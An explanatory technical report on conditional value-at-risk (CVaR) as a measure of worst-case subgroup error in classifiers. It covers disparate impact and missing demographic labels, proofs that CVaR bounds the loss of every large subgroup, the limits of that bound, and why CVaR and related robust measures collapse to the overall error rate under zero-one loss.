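# Conditional value-at-risk as a measure of worst-case subgroup error, and its use to reduce disparate impact in classifiers

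## Classification errors, group disparities and conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst-off share of a population, such as the 10% of people whom a system serves worst. The measure comes from finance. Machine-learning researchers adopted it because a system that is accurate overall can still be wrong very often about a minority, and because CVaR can be computed without knowing who belongs to which group. Its value equals the largest average loss that any subgroup of at least the chosen size can suffer.

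A classifier is a rule that assigns a case to a class based on facts about the case, called features. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income and payment history and return "approve" or "reject". To build a classifier, engineers need a number for how bad each prediction is, called the loss. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average over many people is the error rate.

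People usually care about the zero-one loss, but it is awkward to train on. A tiny change to a classifier's parameters usually changes none of its answers, so the error rate stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters. Engineers therefore minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A common one is cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. It is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one.

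Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in the technical literature, means choosing the parameters θ that make the average loss over the training data as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the *i*-th of *n* training examples (a person's features together with the correct answer) and ℓ is the loss. Every example has weight 1/*n*, so a group that makes up a tenth of the data has a tenth of the influence on the result.

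Suppose 2,000 people apply for loans, 200 of them from a minority group. The classifier misclassifies 80 of the 200 (40%) and 90 of the other 1,800 (5%). Its overall error rate is only 8.5%, but nearly half of the 170 mistakes fall on the minority, who make up a tenth of the applicants. Minimising the average error does little to correct this. Cutting the majority's error rate by one percentage point removes 18 mistakes, while raising the minority's by eight points adds 16, so a change that does both still lowers the average.

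Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, called this combination of a low average loss and a high loss in some small group "representation disparity". Their leading example was speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy make many errors on minority accents, and they cited similar findings in face recognition, language identification and automatic video captioning. They wanted to control the highest average loss in any group, which under the zero-one loss is the worst-group error (40% in the loan example). They took this aim from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle calls for making the worst-off group as well off as possible, and they treated predictive accuracy as the good that a system distributes.

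### Error disparity and disparate impact

The gap between 40% and 5% in the loan example is an error disparity, a difference between groups in how often the classifier is wrong. Disparate impact is a difference in how often groups receive the favourable decision, regardless of whether the decision is correct or what anyone intended. It is measured by the selection-rate ratio, which is the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest. A group's selection rate is the fraction of its members who get the loan or the job, so a ratio of 1 means that all groups are selected at the same rate.

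US employment practice applies a threshold to this ratio, known as the four-fifths rule. Under guidelines from 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), generally regards a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few applicants. An employer can defend a procedure that has adverse impact by validating it, for instance with data showing that test scores predict job performance. The agency now plans to withdraw the guidelines, but the statute's own provisions on disparate impact stay in force, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) pointed out.

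Classifiers with the same error rates can have different selection rates. In the example of the 2,000 applicants, suppose that half of each group would repay a loan and that the bank approves half of the majority. If the 80 mistakes about the minority are 40 wrongful rejections and 40 wrongful approvals, the bank approves 100 of the 200 minority applicants. The selection-rate ratio is then 1, and the classifier passes the four-fifths test despite an error disparity of 35 percentage points. If all 80 mistakes are instead wrongful rejections, both groups' error rates stay the same, but the bank approves only 20 of the 200 minority applicants, and the ratio is 10% over 50%, or 0.2.

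A classifier that makes no errors, and so has no error disparity, can still have a disparate impact. If 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay a loan, it approves the groups at those rates, and the ratio of approval rates is 0.5.

Research papers often report selection rates under the name "demographic parity", and many use the difference between the rates, whereas the four-fifths rule uses the ratio. For example, Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured the largest gap in positive prediction rates between any two groups. The choice between difference and ratio matters most when the favourable decision is rare. Selection rates of 4% and 2% are two percentage points apart, but their ratio is 0.5.

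Much of the CVaR literature uses "fairness" to refer to error disparity. Hashimoto and colleagues defined unfairness as representation disparity, and they listed disparate impact among other researchers' approaches, which require group labels. *Fairness risk measures* (2019), which derives a training objective from CVaR, defines fairness as comparable expected losses across groups. With an ordinary loss, neither definition involves selection rates. So when a paper reports that CVaR made a classifier fairer, the finding is normally about how errors are distributed across groups, and it doesn't show whether the groups' chances of getting a loan became more equal.

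### Why group labels are often missing

The bank often does not know which group each applicant belongs to, so it cannot measure the worst-group error and train against it directly. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for this situation and describes the legal rules that contribute to it. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts the collection of data that reveal ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion or union membership. US credit rules, by the survey's account, require lenders to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, so lenders are responsible for disparities they cannot directly observe.

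People also decline to answer. Some job applicants withhold their gender when the other gender dominates the field, for fear of discrimination, and the survey cites a figure that only 14% of teenage users share a complete profile on Meta. Tomar adds that many institutions never collected the labels or hold inconsistent records, and that labels can be missing more often for some groups than for others. When that happens, the people with labels don't represent those without them.

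Group data may become even scarcer in the United States. Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending a reporting requirement that dates from 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees must file yearly counts of their workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten job categories. These totals cannot serve as labels for training a classifier on individuals, but they are one way outsiders can see how groups fare.

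An organisation that can collect any data it likes must still decide which data to collect. Hashimoto and colleagues observed that it can be unclear in advance which demographic groups need protection, and a system's errors do not always follow the obvious categories. Wang and colleagues give the example of Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis software. The study sorted faces by skin type because racial categories change over time and from place to place. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the writer's dialect may matter most for software that flags toxic comments.

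Groups also overlap, and audits of one attribute at a time can miss harm to people in the overlap. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men are equally large groups, and the error rate is 30% for Black women and white men and 10% for Black men and white women. An audit by race finds 20% for both races, and an audit by sex finds 20% for both sexes, so neither audit finds a disparity. Tomar uses the established term "fairness gerrymandering" for models that look acceptable on each reported attribute but harm people with some combination of them. Checking every combination is practical for two attributes, but ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, and most data sets have too few people in many of them to estimate an error rate reliably.

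One response is to guess the missing group labels from other information, such as an address. Wang and colleagues warn that when the guesses correlate only weakly with the true groups, the measured bias can be too low or too high. CVaR does not require the labels.

### Conditional value-at-risk

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, studied how investors could limit the risk of large losses. The popular measure of that risk was value-at-risk (VaR). At a confidence level of 95%, VaR is the smallest amount that the loss will stay within with 95% probability. It doesn't measure the size of losses beyond that threshold, so two portfolios can have the same VaR even if those losses are mild for one and ruinous for the other. Rockafellar and Uryasev also pointed out that the VaR of two portfolios held together can be greater than the sum of their separate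 VaRs. VaR is also hard to minimise, because it can have many local minima as the holdings change.

CVaR is the average of the losses at or beyond the VaR threshold. It already went by names such as "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" when Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced a practical way to minimise it. Their method finds the VaR threshold in the same calculation, and they noted that it would also work outside finance.

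To carry the idea over to classifiers, replace the possible outcomes for one portfolio with the people in a population. Suppose ten people have these losses, in order:

0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 1.2, 2.0

The ordinary average is 0.5. The average over the worst-off 20%, the last two people, is 1.6, and over the worst-off 10% it is 2.0. If the share isn't a whole number of people, one person is counted fractionally. The worst-off 25% consists of the last two people and half of the third from the end, so the average is (2.0 + 1.2 + 0.25) / 2.5 = 1.38. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided this complication by assuming that losses vary continuously, so that no single value has positive probability. This assumption fails for a finite list of people and for the zero-one loss, which is always 0 or 1.

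In this report, α is the share of the population with the highest losses, and "CVaR at share α" is the average loss over that share. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it rises or stays the same. Choosing α therefore sets the size of the smallest subgroup to cover. Notation differs between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev used the confidence level β, which equals 1 − α. Their usual values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to shares of 10%, 5% and 1%. They used the letter α for the loss threshold. Some machine-learning papers write α for the confidence level, so their α = 0.9 is a share of 10%.

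CVaR can be applied to individuals or to groups, and the two versions give different numbers. Individual-level CVaR, used in the example above, ranks people by their individual losses and needs no group labels. Group-level CVaR computes the average loss of each known group, then averages over the worst-off groups that together make up the α share. *Fairness risk measures* uses the group-level version, with groups defined by a sensitive feature such as race or gender.

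Suppose that in the list of ten the people with losses of 2.0 and 0.2 form a minority group and the other eight form the majority. The minority's average loss is 1.1 and the majority's is 0.35. At α = 20%, group-level CVaR is 1.1, the minority's average, while individual-level CVaR is still 1.6. The individual-level figure is higher because it averages the two highest losses in the list, one of which belongs to a member of the majority. If the 20% minority is the only group of concern, 1.6 overstates how badly the classifier treats it. But 1.6 can be computed without knowing who is in the minority, and no group of two or more people among the ten can have a higher average loss.

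## Why conditional value-at-risk equals the worst average loss over subgroups of a given size

As with pairs in a list of ten people, no subgroup of at least the chosen size in a whole population has an average loss above CVaR, whatever the subgroup's composition. The proof is short and shows which subgroups this guarantee covers.

### Three formulas for CVaR

Let P be the population, L the loss of a person drawn at random from P, and E[·] the average over P. If the average loss is finite, CVaR at share α has three equivalent formulas.

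The tail average is the definition used so far. Line people up from the highest loss to the lowest, and let *q*(*t*) be the loss of the person a share *t* of the way down the line. CVaR is the average of *q* over the first α of the line:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q(t)\,dt$$

The threshold formula replaces the sorting with a search for a single number, η:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\;\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(L-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

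Here (*x*)₊ means *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, so only losses above η count, and only by the amount of the excess. Rockafellar and Uryasev used this formula to make CVaR practical to minimise. With it, a computer can adjust η and the classifier's parameters together.

The subgroup formula is the largest average loss over reweighted versions of the population:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \sup_{Q:\; dQ/dP \,\le\, 1/\alpha} E_Q[L]$$

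Q is a distribution over the same people as P, and its density dQ/dP is how many times as common a person is under Q as under P. If Q is P restricted to a subgroup that makes up 20% of the population, the subgroup's members are five times as common under Q as under P, and everyone else is absent. With α = 0.2 the density is capped at 5, so this subgroup qualifies. A subgroup that makes up 10% of the population does not qualify, because its members have a density of 10.

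*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives all three formulas in one lemma. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) uses the density cap, known in risk theory as the "risk envelope".

For a worked example, take ten people with these losses:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.9

The mean is 0.5. At α = 0.2 the tail average is (1.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.4. The subgroup formula gives the same answer. Each person has a weight of 10% in P, and Q can multiply that by at most 5, so the worst Q puts 50% on each of the two highest losses. The threshold formula takes a few trials:

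| η | Average excess over η | Formula at α = 0.2 | Formula at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.55 | 1.48 |

Raising η slightly increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by that amount times the share of people with a loss above η, divided by α. Raising η therefore lowers the total as long as more than α of the population has a loss above it, and the total is smallest when η is the VaR threshold. At α = 0.2, exactly two people have a loss above η when η is at least 0.6 and below 0.9, so the total is 1.4 for every η from 0.6 to 0.9.

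### Why the formulas agree

The density cap has a plainer meaning. Q satisfies it exactly when the population splits into a share α distributed as Q and a remainder distributed as some Q′:

$$P = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)Q'$$

If the split exists, then αQ cannot exceed P anywhere, because the weights in Q′ cannot be negative. So the density of Q is at most 1/α. For the converse, suppose the density *h* of Q is at most 1/α, and define Q′ as (P − αQ)/(1 − α). The density of Q′ is (1 − α*h*)/(1 − α), which is never negative and has an average of 1 over P because the average of *h* is 1. So Q′ is a proper distribution and the split exists.

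Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, use such a split to describe a hidden minority. In their setting, the data mix two unknown subpopulations, and the modeller knows only a lower bound on the minority's share. Subgroups larger than α also satisfy the cap, because a subgroup of share *a* has density 1/*a* on its members, which is below 1/α.

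The proof that the formulas agree has two halves. One half shows that no permitted Q has an average loss above the threshold formula. For any η and any Q with density *h* ≤ 1/α,

$$E_Q[L] = \eta + E_Q[L-\eta] \;\le\; \eta + E_Q[(L-\eta)_+] = \eta + E[h\,(L-\eta)_+] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}E[(L-\eta)_+]$$

The first inequality holds because replacing negative numbers with zero cannot lower an average. The equality after it rewrites an average over Q as a weighted average over P. The last inequality uses the cap on *h*. Since the result holds for every η, it holds for the η that makes the right-hand side smallest.

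The other half finds a Q that reaches this limit. Let η\* be the VaR threshold, so that at most α of the population has a loss above η\* and at least α has a loss of η\* or more. Give density 1/α to everyone above η\* and density 0 to everyone below. If people exactly at η\* are needed to fill the share α, give them density *c*/α, with *c* between 0 and 1 chosen to make the total come to α. Call this distribution Q\*. It consists of the α share of people with the highest losses, so its average loss is the tail average. Under Q\*, nobody has a loss below η\*, and people exactly at η\* have no excess over it. Therefore

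$$E_{Q^*}[L] = \eta^* + E_{Q^*}[L-\eta^*] = \eta^* + \frac{1}{\alpha}E[(L-\eta^*)_+]$$

The right-hand side is the threshold formula at η\*. The first half showed that the average loss under any permitted Q is at most the formula's minimum, and the average loss under Q\* equals the formula's value at η\*. So η\* must be a minimiser, Q\* must be a worst subgroup, and all three formulas give the same number.

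### People who count as a fraction

At α = 0.25, Q can give each person a weight of at most 40%. The worst Q puts 40% on the loss of 1.9, 40% on 0.9 and the remaining 20% on 0.6, for an average loss of 1.24. The person with a loss of 0.6 counts as half a member of the subgroup because their weight is half the maximum.

No subgroup with at least 25% of the ten people has this average, because it must have at least three members, and the worst three average 1.13. When people cannot be divided, CVaR is therefore an upper bound that can be slightly higher than the worst subgroup's average. It is exact if each of the ten represents a tenth of a large population, because a subgroup can then include half of the people represented by the one with a loss of 0.6. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) allows partial membership in the definition by letting each outcome's membership be any number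 from 0 to 1.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, illustrated this difference with two bonds that never default together. Suppose each has a 3% chance of default and a default costs 100. At α = 4%, the CVaR of the first bond is 100 × 3/4 = 75. But an event with a probability of at least 4% must include more than the first bond's default. The worst such event consists of both bonds' defaults, and the average loss on the first bond over that event is 50. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the difference disappears when losses vary continuously. In a data set of 10,000 people it is usually negligible, because one person is only 0.01% of the total.

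A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR threshold. This also fails when losses are tied or when reaching the exact subgroup size would require splitting a person. In the example, the threshold at α = 0.25 is 0.6. Averaging the losses at or above it gives 1.13, averaging only those above it gives 1.4, and the correct value is 1.24. Rockafellar and Uryasev's follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended their theory to discrete losses and finite samples. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) points out that the threshold formula holds whether or not losses vary continuously.

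### The bound for named groups

Suppose the population contains groups such as men, women and speakers of a minority dialect. The groups may overlap, and the modeller need not know who belongs to them. If each group makes up at least a share α of the population, none can have an average loss above CVaR at share α.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved this in *DORO* by writing out the split. For a group with share *p* ≥ α, they take Q to be the distribution of its members. The remainder Q′ then contains the rest of the group, with weight (*p* − α)/(1 − α), and everyone outside it, with weight (1 − *p*)/(1 − α). Neither weight is negative, so Q is one of the distributions that CVaR covers.

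CVaR also has a fixed place relative to another measure in this literature. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means training against the worst distribution in some set around the data. Minimising CVaR is DRO over the set of distributions with density at most 1/α. Hashimoto and colleagues used a different set, a ball in χ² divergence. It contains every Q for which E[(*h* − 1)²], the average squared difference between its density and 1, is at most (1/α − 1)². The highest average loss in this ball is the χ²-DRO value, and

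$$\text{worst-group loss} \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \chi^2\text{-DRO}$$

The second inequality holds because the ball contains every Q allowed in the definition of CVaR. If α is at most one half and *h* lies between 0 and 1/α, then (*h* − 1)² is at most (1/α − 1)². When α is above one half, the inequality can fail. For example, a subgroup with 80% of the population has a χ² divergence of 0.25, but the radius at α = 0.8 is only 0.0625. Zhai and colleagues' proof omits the condition that α is at most one half, but this rarely matters in practice because the smallest of several non-overlapping groups cannot exceed half the population.

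The χ² ball is much larger than necessary. A radius of 1/α − 1 covers every subgroup of share α or more, because E[*h*²] is at most 1/α when *h* is at most 1/α and averages 1. In the ten-person example at α = 0.2, CVaR is 1.4, and the χ²-DRO value is about 1.53 with the smaller radius of 4. It rises to 1.9 with Hashimoto and colleagues' radius of 16, because Q can then put all its weight on the worst-off person.

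In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) give the same ordering for a finite data set, with the average of the *N*α highest losses in the middle. They minimise that average instead of the χ²-DRO value, as a more efficient way to help the worst-off group.

### What the guarantee assumes

The bound holds for any number of groups, however they are defined and whether or not they overlap, as long as each group's share is at least α. It can fail for smaller groups. In the example, the person with a loss of 1.9 is a group of 10%, and CVaR at 20% is only 1.4. If losses are never negative, a group of share *p* below α still has an average loss of at most α/*p* times CVaR, so the limit doubles for a group half the assumed minimum size.

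The modeller must therefore know something about group sizes without having the group labels. Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest using a known group as a guide. In a data set on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they wanted good performance for patients aged 50 or over of every race, and the smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data. They also suggest setting the highest acceptable loss and finding the smallest share at which CVaR does not exceed it. In the ten-person example, with a limit of 1.0, that share is about 37%, so every subgroup larger than this has an acceptable average loss.

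Li, Yao and colleagues propose estimating the share with randomised response, a survey method. Each participant tosses a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they toss again and let the second coin choose the answer. If gender is the sensitive attribute and β is the fraction who answer "female", the true fraction is 2β − 1/2, yet no single answer reveals anyone's gender. If 30% answer "female", the estimate is 10%. The coin tosses add noise to this estimate. With 1,000 participants its standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, so a cautious modeller would set α well below 10%.

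The data must also come from the population that the classifier will serve. The guarantee depends on a group's share of the data, and data sets often underrepresent the people most at risk. Li, Namkoong and Xia cite more than 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute, in which fewer than 5% of participants were non-white. CVaR at 10% on such data gives no guarantee for non-white patients as a group, even if they make up far more than 10% of the patients doctors later treat. The guarantee also fails if the group's members in the data are easier cases than those outside the data, because their measured losses are too low.

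Even with representative data, the CVaR of a sample only estimates the population's CVaR. The estimate depends mainly on the highest fraction α of the losses, so a sample of 1,000 people at α = 0.05 provides only 50 tail observations. The sample should exclude anyone in the classifier's training data, since a model that has memorised its training examples can have very low losses on them.

Finally, the guarantee measures harm by average loss. If wrongly refusing a loan hurts an applicant more than wrongly granting one, two groups with the same average loss can suffer very different harm. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019) give this example in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* and respond by comparing losses only among people with the same true outcome. Hashimoto and colleagues found a smaller mismatch in a text autocomplete system, whose users seemed to value having slang completed more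 than the training loss reflected. A group average can also hide higher individual losses. In the numerical example, the worst pair has an average loss of 1.4, but one of the two has a loss of 1.9.

### Why the guarantee needs a minimum size

Protecting groups of every size would be better, but no finite data set can support that guarantee. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the highest loss in the population, and a sample may not include the person who has that loss.

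Khani and colleagues made this precise with a measure called maximum weighted loss discrepancy. For each group *g*, it takes the difference between the group's average loss and the population's, multiplies it by a weight *w*(*g*), and reports the largest result:

$$\max_g \; w(g)\,\big|E[L \mid g] - E[L]\big|$$

They proved that if every group has the same weight regardless of size, no method can estimate this quantity reliably from a sample of reasonable size. The proof constructs two populations that no method can distinguish using such a sample, although the quantity is below one half for one population and at least one half for the other. For example, if a group made up of one person in 100,000 has a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0, a sample of 1,000 people includes no one from that group about 99% of the time.

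Estimation becomes possible when the weight shrinks with the group's size. Khani and colleagues set the weight to the group's share raised to a power *k* between 0 and 1. A smaller *k* gives small groups more weight but requires more data. The sample size they show to be sufficient grows as 1/ε^(2+2/*k*), where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies it by 16 at *k* = 1 and by 64 at *k* = 1/2. The computation is as easy as for CVaR, because after sorting people by loss, one need only check groups of those with the highest losses or those with the lowest.

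CVaR corresponds to a weight of 1 for groups of share α or more and 0 for smaller ones. Khani and colleagues note this equivalence, which requires allowing fractional group membership. It applies only to groups with above-average losses, because CVaR ignores groups that do unusually well. The gradual weights avoid this sudden cutoff, but their guarantee weakens as groups get smaller. If the measure is 0.1 with *k* = 1/2, a group with 25% of the population can differ from the average by at most 0.2, and one with 4% by at most 0.5. For a group with 1%, the bound is 1, which is no limit if losses run from 0 to 1.

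### When the bound is close and when it is loose

CVaR equals the worst-group loss when the worst-off group is exactly the α share of people with the highest losses. In the ten-person example, this happens if the people with losses of 1.9 and 0.9 form the minority. More generally, CVaR is close to the worst-group loss when losses are similar within groups and different between them. Hashimoto and colleagues expected their χ²-DRO bound to be tight under the same condition.

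The bound is loose when a group that does well on average contains a minority of people with very high losses. Suppose one group makes up 20% of the population and everyone in it has a loss of 0.8. In the other group, three quarters have a loss of 0.2 and one quarter have a loss of 1.4, for an average of 0.5. That high-loss quarter is also 20% of the population, so CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1.4 and is computed entirely from people in the better-off group, while the worst-group loss is 0.8.

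Minimising CVaR can then harm the group it should protect. Suppose a new classifier cuts the losses of 1.4 to 1.0 but raises the smaller group's losses from 0.8 to 0.95. CVaR falls from 1.4 to 1.0, while the worst-group loss rises to 0.95. The guarantee still holds, since 0.95 is below 1.0, but CVaR is only an upper bound on the worst-group loss, and reducing it does not necessarily reduce that loss.

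Hashimoto and colleagues called their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the hidden minorities it protects may differ from the demographic groups known to suffer from historical and societal bias. The bound is also loose when high losses come from chance, because CVaR collects the unlucky people from every group into one subgroup. Duchi and colleagues reduce this effect by considering only subgroups that can be defined by a person's features. The bound is especially loose under the zero-one loss, since the worst subgroup can consist entirely of people the classifier misclassified.

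### What the bound implies about gaps

A lower worst-group loss does not imply a smaller gap between groups. In the example above, the gap between the two groups' average losses grew from 0.3 to 0.55 while CVaR fell. The gap can grow even if both groups benefit. If one group's loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and the other's from 0.6 to 0.2, the gap rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

Li, Yao and colleagues argue that improving the worst-off group reduces the accuracy gap between any two groups, because that gap is at most 1 minus the worst group's accuracy. This bound is correct, but it only limits how large the gap can be. If the worst-group error falls from 40% to 30%, the largest possible gap falls from 40 to 30 percentage points, but the actual gap could still rise from 5 to 25 points.

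Limiting the gap more closely requires both ends of the distribution. Let *B* be the average loss over the α share of people with the lowest losses. The argument that puts CVaR above every sufficiently large group also puts *B* below every such group. So if two groups each make up at least α of the population,

$$\text{gap between their average losses} \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - B_\alpha$$

In the ten-person example at α = 0.2, this is 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the gap reaches that value if one group consists of the two people with the highest losses and the other of the two with the lowest. The limit is lower when 20% of the population is compared with everyone else. The other eight people's losses average at least 0.275, so the gap is at most 1.125, and neither limit requires group labels to compute.

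Minimising CVaR targets only the first term of this bound. A training method could shrink the difference by raising *B* instead, which means serving the best-off people worse. Giving all ten people a loss of 1.4 would eliminate every gap without lowering CVaR.

The variance of the losses also limits how far a group's average loss can be from the population average, without requiring group labels. Khani and colleagues showed that for a group with share *p*, the difference is at most the standard deviation of individual losses divided by √*p*. When they added a variance penalty to ordinary training on four data sets (recidivism, credit ratings, income and crime rates), they could halve the variance while raising the average loss by only 2–3%. They applied the penalty separately to people with each true outcome, so it limits gaps between groups among, say, applicants who would repay, but doesn't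 directly limit the gap between whole groups.

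## What changes when a classifier is scored only as right or wrong

The bound on subgroup losses holds for any loss, but under the zero-one loss it reduces to simple arithmetic. Take a deterministic classifier, meaning one that always gives the same answer about the same person, and let *e* be its error rate. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\{1,\; e/\alpha\}$$

If people are ordered from highest loss to lowest, the first fraction *e* have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. If *e* is at most α, the worst-off share α contains all the mistakes, so its average loss is *e*/α. If *e* is larger than α, the worst-off share consists entirely of mistakes and its average loss is 1. The threshold formula gives the same result. For η between 0 and 1 it equals η + (1 − η)*e*/α, which is linear in η, so its minimum is the smaller of its values at the two ends, *e*/α at η = 0 and 1 at η = 1.

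Since *e*/α rises with *e*, the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR, whatever the value of α. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this and shows that if the lowest achievable error rate is below α, the classifiers that minimize CVaR are exactly those that minimize the error rate. If every available classifier misclassifies at least a fraction α of the population, they all have a CVaR of 1, so CVaR cannot be used to rank them.

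Suppose α is 0.2 and one group makes up 20% of the population. Three classifiers make their mistakes in different places:

| Classifier | Overall error | Error in the 20% group | Error among everyone else | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| C | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0.6 |

CVaR gives A and B the same score, and it ranks C below A even though C's worst-group error is 12% and A's is 50%. This is because CVaR depends only on the list of losses, which doesn't record who the mistakes fall on. A and B produce the same list, with one tenth ones and nine tenths zeros. The guarantee is still true, but it follows from the overall error rate alone. If a classifier is wrong about 10% of people, it cannot be wrong about more than half of any fifth of the population.

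Penalizing some mistakes more than others does not necessarily make CVaR rank classifiers differently from average loss. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* includes a more general identity, in which CVaR equals the average loss divided by α for any non-negative loss that is zero for at least 1 − α of the population. Suppose the loss is 5 for wrongly refusing a loan, 1 for wrongly approving one and 0 for a correct decision. Among classifiers that err on at most 20% of applicants, CVaR at 20% then gives the same ranking as average loss, which ordinary training minimizes.

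### Other robust measures

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already found the same collapse in a wider family of DRO methods. These methods use f-divergences, such as the χ² divergence, which measure how far a reweighted population is from the original by averaging a convex function of the density. Hu and colleagues proved that, as long as the DRO value is below 1, one classifier has a lower DRO value than another exactly when it has a lower error rate. The worst distribution shifts weight from people the classifier classifies correctly to people it misclassifies, and the amount it can shift depends only on how many people are in each category.

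For χ²-DRO the calculation is short. If the ball has radius ρ, the worst distribution raises the weight of every misclassified person by the same factor, and the DRO value is

$$\min\{1,\; e + \sqrt{\rho\, e(1-e)}\}$$

With ρ = 4, the smaller of the two radii that cover every subgroup of 20% or more, A and B both score 0.70 and C scores 0.77. Hashimoto and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 16. With that radius, any classifier that is wrong about more than 1 person in 17 scores 1, so A, B and C all tie.

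*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the result to many other ways of summarising losses, including the median and other quantiles. All these results hold because a zero-one loss has only two possible values, so the error rate determines its whole distribution and therefore any summary of it.

Ordinary training on the zero-one loss therefore solves the robust problem on the training data. Solving it for the population may still take more data, as Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) showed in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*. The square root in the χ² formula is steep near zero, so at ρ = 4 an error rate of 0.01% gives a DRO value of 2%. Getting the DRO value below a small target ε requires an error rate of about ε²/ρ. If one of the available classifiers is perfect, the number of examples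 needed to find a good one therefore grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for the ordinary error rate. If none is perfect, ordinary learning already needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, and χ²-DRO leaves that exponent unchanged. CVaR has a smaller effect because it only multiplies the error rate by 1/α. At α = 0.2, learning takes about five times as much data when one of the classifiers is perfect.

Hu and colleagues blamed the collapse partly on the freedom to reweight each person separately. Where Duchi and colleagues limit the subgroups to those defined by features, Hu and colleagues fixed a grouping in advance and let the worst distribution change only the sizes of the groups. With a χ² ball of moderate radius δ, the measure then becomes

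$$\text{overall error} + \sqrt{\delta}\times\text{standard deviation of the groups' error rates}$$

where each group counts in proportion to its size. At δ = 0.5, A scores 0.24, B scores 0.10 and C scores 0.12, so C now ranks well ahead of A. The price is that somebody has to supply the groups. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, on a data set of letters, the groups were the classes themselves. Training on this measure cut the error under the worst permitted mix of classes from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 14.3% to 19.3%.

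### Training on a surrogate loss

Engineers train on cross-entropy or another surrogate loss, so the collapse does not by itself determine which classifier CVaR training produces. Two misclassified people can have very different cross-entropy losses, so the classifier with the lowest CVaR need not be the one with the lowest average loss. But the guarantee then limits average cross-entropy in every large subgroup, which only weakly limits the subgroup's error rate.

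With two classes, a classifier is wrong only when it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so each mistake has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A subgroup's error rate is therefore at most its average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. If the CVaR of cross-entropy is 0.5, no subgroup of share α can have an error rate above 72%. Counting mistakes directly always gives a limit at least as tight, because each mistake adds at least 0.69 to the total cross-entropy. A low CVaR of cross-entropy therefore guarantees nothing about group error rates beyond what the overall error rate already guarantees. Minimizing it in training may still produce a classifier with a lower worst-group error rate, but only experiments can show that.

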